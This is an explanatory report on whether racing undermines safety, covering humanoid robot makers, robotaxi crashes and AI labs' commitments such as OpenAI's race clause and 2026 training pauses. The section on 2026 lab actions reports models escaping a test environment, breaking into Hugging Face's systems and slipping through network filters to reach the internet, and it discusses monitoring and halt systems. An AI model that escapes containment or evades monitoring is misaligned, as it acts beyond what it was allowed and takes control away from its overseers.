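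Public places are likely to have large numbers of robots before they have suitable rules. Humanoids already entertain crowds, and Qazinform mentions one that helps traffic police in China. ISO 25785-1 won't apply in public places, and the revised ISO 13482 may not fully cover robots that can fall over. Passers-by haven't agreed to the risk or to being filmed by the robots' cameras. Perlo and colleagues note that it isn't clear how someone in public could refuse to be recorded or find out who holds the data.

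Tau Robotics already sends humanoids to clean homes for paying customers, before the specialised rules are ready. Large-scale use is probably further off, because robots still can't reliably do jobs such as laundry, so there may be time to finish ISO 13482 and IEC 63682. Good rules for semantic safety are less likely to be ready by then. Liu finds that robot-safety standards deal with physical hazards and how robots fit into a workplace, so a robot could meet them and still give someone the wrong medicine. The EU's AI requirements may cover some of these mistakes from August 2028, but families who buy a robot before then will depend mainly on the maker's own tests and their right to sue.

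## Have companies in a hurry put off safety work?

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, a humanoid maker valued at $39 billion, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. The suit concerns his firing and the safety tests he ran there. He claims that Figure dismissed his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

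### What Gruendel alleges

Gruendel started at Figure in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* recounts his complaint. In his first week, he says, he found that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing its robots' risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety plan. But they told him they disliked written product requirements, which worried him because machine safety work normally depends on them.

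Early in 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put Figure's robots in homes, and Gruendel wrote another plan. He says Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. Figure also asked him for a safety plan to show two prospective investors. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his claim that the company "gutted" this plan in the same month it closed a big funding round. Gruendel says he warned executives that investors could see this as fraud.

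In July 2025 he measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He says it struck with 20 times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He told Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injuries, and told Edelberg to move staff away from the robots immediately. He also describes two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep. In the other, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head (Kalil, 2025, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*).

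Gruendel then pushed for a certified emergency stop to protect staff who worked near the robots. He alleges that Figure cooperated at first but later largely abandoned the project, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer didn't like how it looked. Figure fired him on 2 September, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, citing a "change in direction", according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

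A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance, and that his claims were falsehoods it would discredit in court. No verdict or settlement appears to have been published, so his account remains unproven.

Some of the reported evidence is awkward for Figure and some for Gruendel. Figure gave Gruendel a $10,000 raise and a good review only weeks before firing him, and he says it gave a reason other than poor performance when it dismissed him. But Kalil found a LinkedIn post from 30 June 2025 in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach". That post was about the robot's battery, though, and he wrote it before the impact tests.

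The court may never decide whether the robots were dangerous. The California laws that DDG describes protect employees from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation. If an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. A jury could therefore find for either Gruendel or Figure, whether or not the robots were as dangerous as Gruendel says.

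The impact tests are also less damning than they sound, because many industrial robots can break a skull, and factories put fences around them for that reason. Gruendel's more serious allegation is that Figure's employees stood close to the robots without barriers or a reliable emergency stop. Figure has since replaced the robot he tested with Figure 03, which has soft coverings, so his measurements don't show how hard the current model hits.

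Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made a similar claim about a chatbot in June 2026. He says a co-founder fired him just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. His claim is also unproven. People who lose their jobs have their own reasons to sue, and two lawsuits don't establish a pattern. But unless there is an accident, outsiders have few other ways to learn that a company has put off safety work.

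### Agility keeps its robots behind barriers

Agility Robotics makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. Every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers that separate it from employees when it could move into them or fall, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility wants to remove those barriers once its robots have what it calls cooperative safety. Peggy Johnson, its chief executive, says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that this means a robot has to recognise a person walking towards it in an aisle and make itself harmless.

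Some of the necessary safety features came early. In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced that its robot Digit now had a separate safety controller and emergency stop buttons on its body and on a wireless handset. The company also added a Category 1 stop, which two-legged robots need because it cuts power only after the machine has come to rest.

Digit 5, the first version meant to work without a fence, appeared on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It uses sensors and an AI model to look for people, and can walk around them, stop or sit down. If someone still gets too close, a separate controller triggers the response, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

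Agility has more reason than most companies to be careful. Its Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, about twice as much as the average humanoid, so it would release about twice as much energy in a fall from the same height.

Agility expects to give some customers early access to the robot in the first half of 2027 and to make it generally available by the end of that year. Johnson had earlier aimed for full availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *agility robotics sharpens safety focus*. Agility may have needed the extra time for safety work or for something else, such as manufacturing. Johnson had also told McKinsey that "we have solved" the problem of cooperative safety, which looks premature for a robot that customers can't yet use.

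The barriers don't seem to have deterred customers or investors. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports $300 million in orders, and Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. But Agility sells to warehouses and factories, where fences are practical, unlike in homes.

Agility will also have to show that whole fleets are safe, a goal stated in the title of *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). A fleet of 500 robots could complete, in about a month, the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to show that serious failures happen less than once per 100,000 hours. However, only hours among people would count, and earlier Digits logged very few of those during their years behind barriers.

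Other makers are also preparing to remove the safety fences around their robots. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X to do so by about April 2028, just before the planned standard for self-balancing robots. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, says that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but humanoid makers do have less experience.

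### 1X sells a home robot with remote help

1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. NEO is supposed to do some chores by itself. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, an operator controlled it throughout.

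1X dealt early with the precautions that are hardest to add later. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft body, and its motors pull on tendons instead of driving stiff gears. If the two robots' centres of mass were equally high, NEO would release less than a quarter as much energy in a fall as Digit 5. 1X also said NEO would at first avoid hot, heavy and sharp objects. It put off full autonomy, which it can improve with software updates.

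A remote operator also helps with semantic safety, because a person knows not to put a knife in a toy box. But the operator sees the room through cameras, with a delay, and can't help if the connection fails. There is also no such protection when the AI model works alone. Remote control reduces privacy, since a stranger can see inside the home. 1X says owners must approve each session and can blur people or mark rooms as off limits. However, a visitor may not know that anyone is watching.

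Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, told the Journal that the company needs recordings from customers' homes to improve the product. This could be careful iterative deployment or a way to sell an unfinished robot. Outsiders could more easily tell which if 1X published how many hours its robots worked, how often operators stepped in and whether anyone got hurt.

### Known injuries and recalls

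No maker seems to have recalled a general-purpose robot for injuring someone, and there is no well-documented case of one causing a serious injury. Lawsuits over robot injuries mostly involve ordinary machines. For example, *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions*, in Today's General Counsel, describes a worker who is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC. He says that in July 2023 an arm taken from a car production line suddenly released and struck him while it was being dismantled. The arm's counterbalance weight alone exerted a force of 8,000 pounds.

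The lack of known injuries is not good evidence that humanoid robots are safe, because nobody has published a count of the hours they have worked or of any injuries. If the roughly 2,000 humanoids in real-world use in 2025 had each worked 500 hours without seriously injuring anyone, those million hours would be enough to show with 95% confidence that serious injuries happened less than once per 330,000 hours. But many of the robots worked behind fences or in small trials.

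Investors now routinely examine a robotics company's insurance, incident history and safety documents, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). That should reward careful companies, but a company that never records its near misses can show investors a cleaner history than one that records them all.

### Uber's fatal crash

Self-driving cars are a better-documented precedent, because US companies have to report crashes and investigators have examined the worst ones. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did.

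The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, so it was about 110 metres away. A car braking hard at that speed can stop in about 30 metres. But Uber hadn't designed its software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

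Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash. The company had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, because false alarms had been making its cars brake. The car covered nearly 20 metres in that second. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

Other decisions by Uber had removed protections that might have saved Herzberg. The car was a Volvo with a built-in emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided a collision in 17. Uber had also reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

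The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and found that Arizona had done too little to oversee the testing. They did not try to establish whether competition had led Uber to neglect safety.

Other evidence also suggests that Uber was in a hurry. Soon after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's team was preparing to show its new chief executive a smooth ride and hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. Its cars were struggling to drive 13 miles without a person intervening. The Information later revealed that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, had emailed executives to warn that the cars were hitting things too often. Gruendel says he gave similar warnings, but in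 Miller's case the email became public and a federal investigation later confirmed serious problems at Uber.

The one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the smaller crew are stronger evidence than the death itself, because Uber chose them before the crash. The death could have been bad luck, though that is unlikely. Americans have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles driven, and Uber's cars had covered perhaps 3 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as ordinary drivers would have had about a 1 in 28 chance of a fatal crash over that distance.

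Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months. Investors including Toyota and SoftBank still agreed in April 2019 to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But in December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, expanded fast. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and it was already preparing to enter several other cities. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

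California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had shown officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, expecting officials to see it for themselves. The video had sometimes frozen because of a poor internet connection. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that employees had set out to deceive the officials. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators.

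The software error was serious, but the way Cruise handled it probably did as much damage. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Its fines over the crash came to only about $2 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so Cruise might have closed even without the crash. But Waymo kept adding customers while Cruise's cars were off the road.

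### Waymo's slower start

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. It had fewer cars than Cruise when Cruise lost its permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, while Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444. These recalls are mostly software updates for every affected car, so they roughly indicate fleet size.

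Waymo has expanded much faster since then. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis after some of them drove past stopped school buses. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 because a software fault made them drive past road closure signs, according to Legal 500. If the 2024 recall covered most of Waymo's fleet, the fleet has grown almost ninefold in just over two years. A fault in one version of the software can now affect thousands of cars at once.

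Waymo also publishes data about its crashes, which others can check against federal reports. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Crashes thought to have caused a serious injury were 85% less common, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common. The researchers chose the human benchmark, and that choice can be disputed, but the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error would not eliminate it.

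Those miles were too few to show that Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers have 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without causing one to be 95% confident of beating that rate. Waymo has also restricted its service to areas it has mapped and tested, so its results may not apply to a city with heavy snow.

### Did haste pay?

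Putting off safety work didn't help Uber or Cruise in the end. Both gave up their robotaxis, while investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars in some cities, so it got access to robotaxis without building a safe one. Waymo was patient, but it also had a parent company, Alphabet, that could fund it for more than a decade, so it might have beaten a reckless competitor simply by outlasting it.

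A small company that focused on safety did much worse. Starsky Robotics, a driverless truck start-up, put a truck on a Florida highway with nobody inside in 2019, then shut down the following year. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that investors had been more excited by new features than by safety work, and that this had contributed to its failure to raise money. He was explaining his own company's failure, so he may have exaggerated the role of safety. Still, today's robot start-ups are more like Starsky than Waymo, since most of them also depend on impressing investors.

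Tesla may have benefited from haste. It put its Autopilot driver-assistance system into customers' cars years before Waymo offered driverless rides to the public, and built a fleet that sends back huge amounts of driving data. In August 2025 a Miami jury returned a $329 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, including $200 million in punitive damages, but Tesla was worth about $1 trillion at the time. The comparison with robotaxis is imperfect because Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it. Even so, looking only at Uber and Cruise would overstate how much haste has hurt companies.

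The cases are also too few to separate haste from other causes. Uber had a distracted operator and Cruise had bad relations with regulators, and either problem could occur in a company that wasn't rushing. Investigators also look hardest at companies that have had accidents, so almost nobody would know if other companies had taken the same shortcuts without an accident.

Robot makers face different regulators, too. Cruise needed permits to carry passengers without a driver, so California was able to take its cars off the road within weeks, and that hurt the company far more than its fines did. A humanoid maker usually has no comparable permit to lose in the United States, so it could keep selling robots during the months or years that an investigation, recall or lawsuit can take.

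## What have AI labs promised to do if a race becomes dangerous?

Like humanoid makers, the labs competing to build AGI have no permit that a US regulator could take away, so a lot depends on whether they hold back voluntarily. OpenAI made the most specific promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which says that if a safer project gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

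### How the race clause works

OpenAI said in the charter that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

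A race could become much safer if one team stepped aside. In the 2013 race model, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead cuts its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front. If the second team dropped out, the leader could choose complete safety. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the other team's from 0.1 to 0.5. But the second team would then be tempted to break its promise, because it could overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.9 and expect a payoff of nearly 0.9. The leader can choose complete safety only if it trusts the other team to stay out.

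OpenAI's rivals have limited grounds for such trust, because OpenAI would decide whether the clause applied. The charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or name an outside judge. OpenAI agreed with Microsoft to have an expert panel verify AGI, but it hasn't announced a panel for this clause. A Chinese lab would probably not count as "value-aligned" however careful it was, since OpenAI has written that it wants democratic AI to win over authoritarian AI.

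The forecast is just as hard to settle. Two well-informed people could put the same lab's chance of building AGI within two years at 35% and 60%, and only one would think the trigger had been met. The rival also has to get close before OpenAI does. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance and itself 65%, it could reasonably keep competing, and the rival could do the same if its estimates were reversed. In the models, close races like this are usually the most dangerous, and the clause is least likely to apply to them.

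OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever used its race clause. It probably came closest in November 2023, when its directors had just fired Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic. The merger didn't happen, Altman returned within days, and nothing suggests that the directors were acting on the clause. A serious attempt to use it might conflict with competition law, which generally restricts agreements between leading rivals not to compete.

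### Staying in front and stepping aside

The charter's race clause is technically compatible with its commitment to stay on the cutting edge. A lab can try to lead and still help whoever gets there first, and having strong researchers and models of its own will make it more useful to another project. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him to argue that OpenAI's legal purpose, to make AGI benefit humanity, takes priority over any wish to build it.

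In practice, OpenAI's commitment to keep up with its rivals makes it harder to honour its commitment to help one that gets ahead. The better OpenAI keeps up, the less often a rival will be clearly ahead, and the more reason the leader has to hurry. Keeping up also takes a huge amount of money from investors, who would probably object to helping a competitor finish first. OpenAI anticipated some of this in its charter, where it put its duty to humanity first and promised to minimise conflicts of interest, but it would have to enforce that promise against its own investors.

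### What the 2026 Principles left out

Altman left the race clause out of OpenAI's Principles of April 2026. The closest he came was to say that he expects OpenAI will sometimes have to work with other AGI projects before going further. This could apply more widely than the clause, because the other projects wouldn't have to be ahead. But he doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing or say what would trigger the cooperation. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) describes a similar shift across the whole document, from long-term risks towards AI's present effects on society and the economy.

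It isn't clear whether the race clause is still in force. OpenAI had the charter on its website in June 2026, but that month it also published a policy agenda in which it named the five Principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). Altman had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI would help to keep that promise by saying whether the clause still applies.

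OpenAI's leaders have since put more emphasis on labs slowing down together. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them when necessary, partly because commercial and national incentives are "hard to escape". This proposal addresses a weakness of the race clause, which would leave every other lab racing after OpenAI stepped aside. Yet the same plan lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and building one would probably speed up the race.

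### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. The first pause came after its models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In August OpenAI said that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, and that many training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. This was roughly what it had promised in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks that requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level.

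The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify someone from biographical clues. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI first stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further.

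Training restarted on 1 October. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, OpenAI had AI agents look for other ways out of its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those systems to the outside. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes its current controls.

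The September pause is good evidence that a leading lab will sometimes stop at its own expense. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a dangerous race, because engineers could fix this fault in days and OpenAI itself decided when it was fixed. If nobody knew how to make the next model safe, a pause might have no obvious end.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security wasn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects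 are continuing.

Six weeks is a short time given how much AI development has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a lab that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress over the next 12 months as it would have made in about 92 weeks at last year's pace.

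Both companies have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not raise overall risk much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause alone while rivals continued.

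### Limits that every lab would share

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that labs adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first test would be whether it could reliably monitor what its model was doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

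OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads N tokens and had given each one, just before seeing it, a probability pᵢ. Its loss L and perplexity are

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^L.

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, while a better model that always gave it one in three would have a perplexity of 3. Labs can measure perplexity after pretraining, before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems by rewarding good results.

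On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that a limit on pretraining loss would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. Lower loss and a higher score on Anthropic's general index of capability both indicate a better model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
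| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also argued that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. And labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

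OpenAI had already accepted part of this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests. Kaplan conceded that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. That is a good reason to keep pretraining loss as one of several measures. Kaplan would also test finished models for their abilities, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

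The labs therefore disagree less about measurement than the exchange might suggest. The larger gap in OpenAI's plan is enforcement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures.

### Do any of these promises cover robots?

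These promises cover robots mostly by accident. The September pause applied to tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, so it presumably stopped any experiments in which those models controlled robots. A shared limit could also delay a general model that robot makers wanted to use. But a specialised robot model might never come near a limit based on predicting text, and a robot can injure someone without having superhuman abilities.

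The labs' safety frameworks concentrate on dangers other than robot injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It takes its definition of catastrophic risk from a California law, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A robot that crushed one person would fall far below that threshold, but a faulty update to thousands of robots might reach it. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks include dangerous weapons and AI that automates AI research, but have no separate category for robots that injure people. Google DeepMind tests robot safety separately, without promising to slow down if a competitor gets close.

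Robot makers have made a narrower promise. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other companies pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, or help others do so. They said they would review customers' plans when possible and look for technical ways to prevent misuse. They didn't object to weapons that governments already used, and they promised nothing about testing or the timing of releases.

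Even this pledge is hard to enforce once a company has sold the robot. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a military exercise in Cambodia. It appeared to be a Unitree model, but Unitree said it didn't sell to the military. Both could be true if the army bought the robot from somebody else.

Military use also prompted Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, to resign in March 2026, just after the company agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. She thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without court oversight, or about weapons that could kill without human authorisation. She said it had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

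Her objection is relevant to racing, even though it wasn't about whether OpenAI's robots were safe to work beside. OpenAI had announced the deal within hours of the US government's break with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its own limits on the same two uses. Under the race clause, OpenAI would help a careful rival that was ahead, but here a rival's caution gave it an opportunity. Altman maintained that his company had secured the same protections.

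### What would make a promise binding?

A promise is binding only if outsiders can check whether its trigger has been met and someone other than the lab can act on it. OpenAI's race clause meets neither condition. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions, so everyone involved is part of the company that would lose money by stopping.

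OpenAI's charitable purpose gives outsiders some power over it. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control of the business after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. But "benefits all of humanity" is a very general purpose, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that it required OpenAI to help a particular competitor. If competition authorities allowed it, OpenAI could make its promise to help a competitor easier to enforce by signing a contract with other labs beforehand, with a named panel to decide when the promise applied.

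Outside assessors could supply the evidence. In September Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

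OpenAI can already halt a research job within 35 seconds. Its Control Room system has to approve the job before the model can produce any output, and it blocks every request if the system itself fails, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI currently decides when to use the system. A regulator with the legal power to order a halt could use it too, and the system's log would help show whether the lab had obeyed.

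Amodei proposes that labs assess risks before each new training run, and he wants Congress to let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a lab could satisfy a law with well-written reports that change nothing. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would know it had reached that point.

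Courts can also punish a lab after the fact. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. The claims are unproven, but if they succeed, other labs will have a financial reason to stop sooner, whatever they have promised.

Robot makers could make binding promises more easily than AGI labs, because injuries are easier to measure than progress towards AGI. A humanoid maker could write into its sales contracts that it will stop shipments if serious injuries, as counted by an insurer, exceed a stated rate per 100,000 hours. Customers could then sue if it kept shipping.
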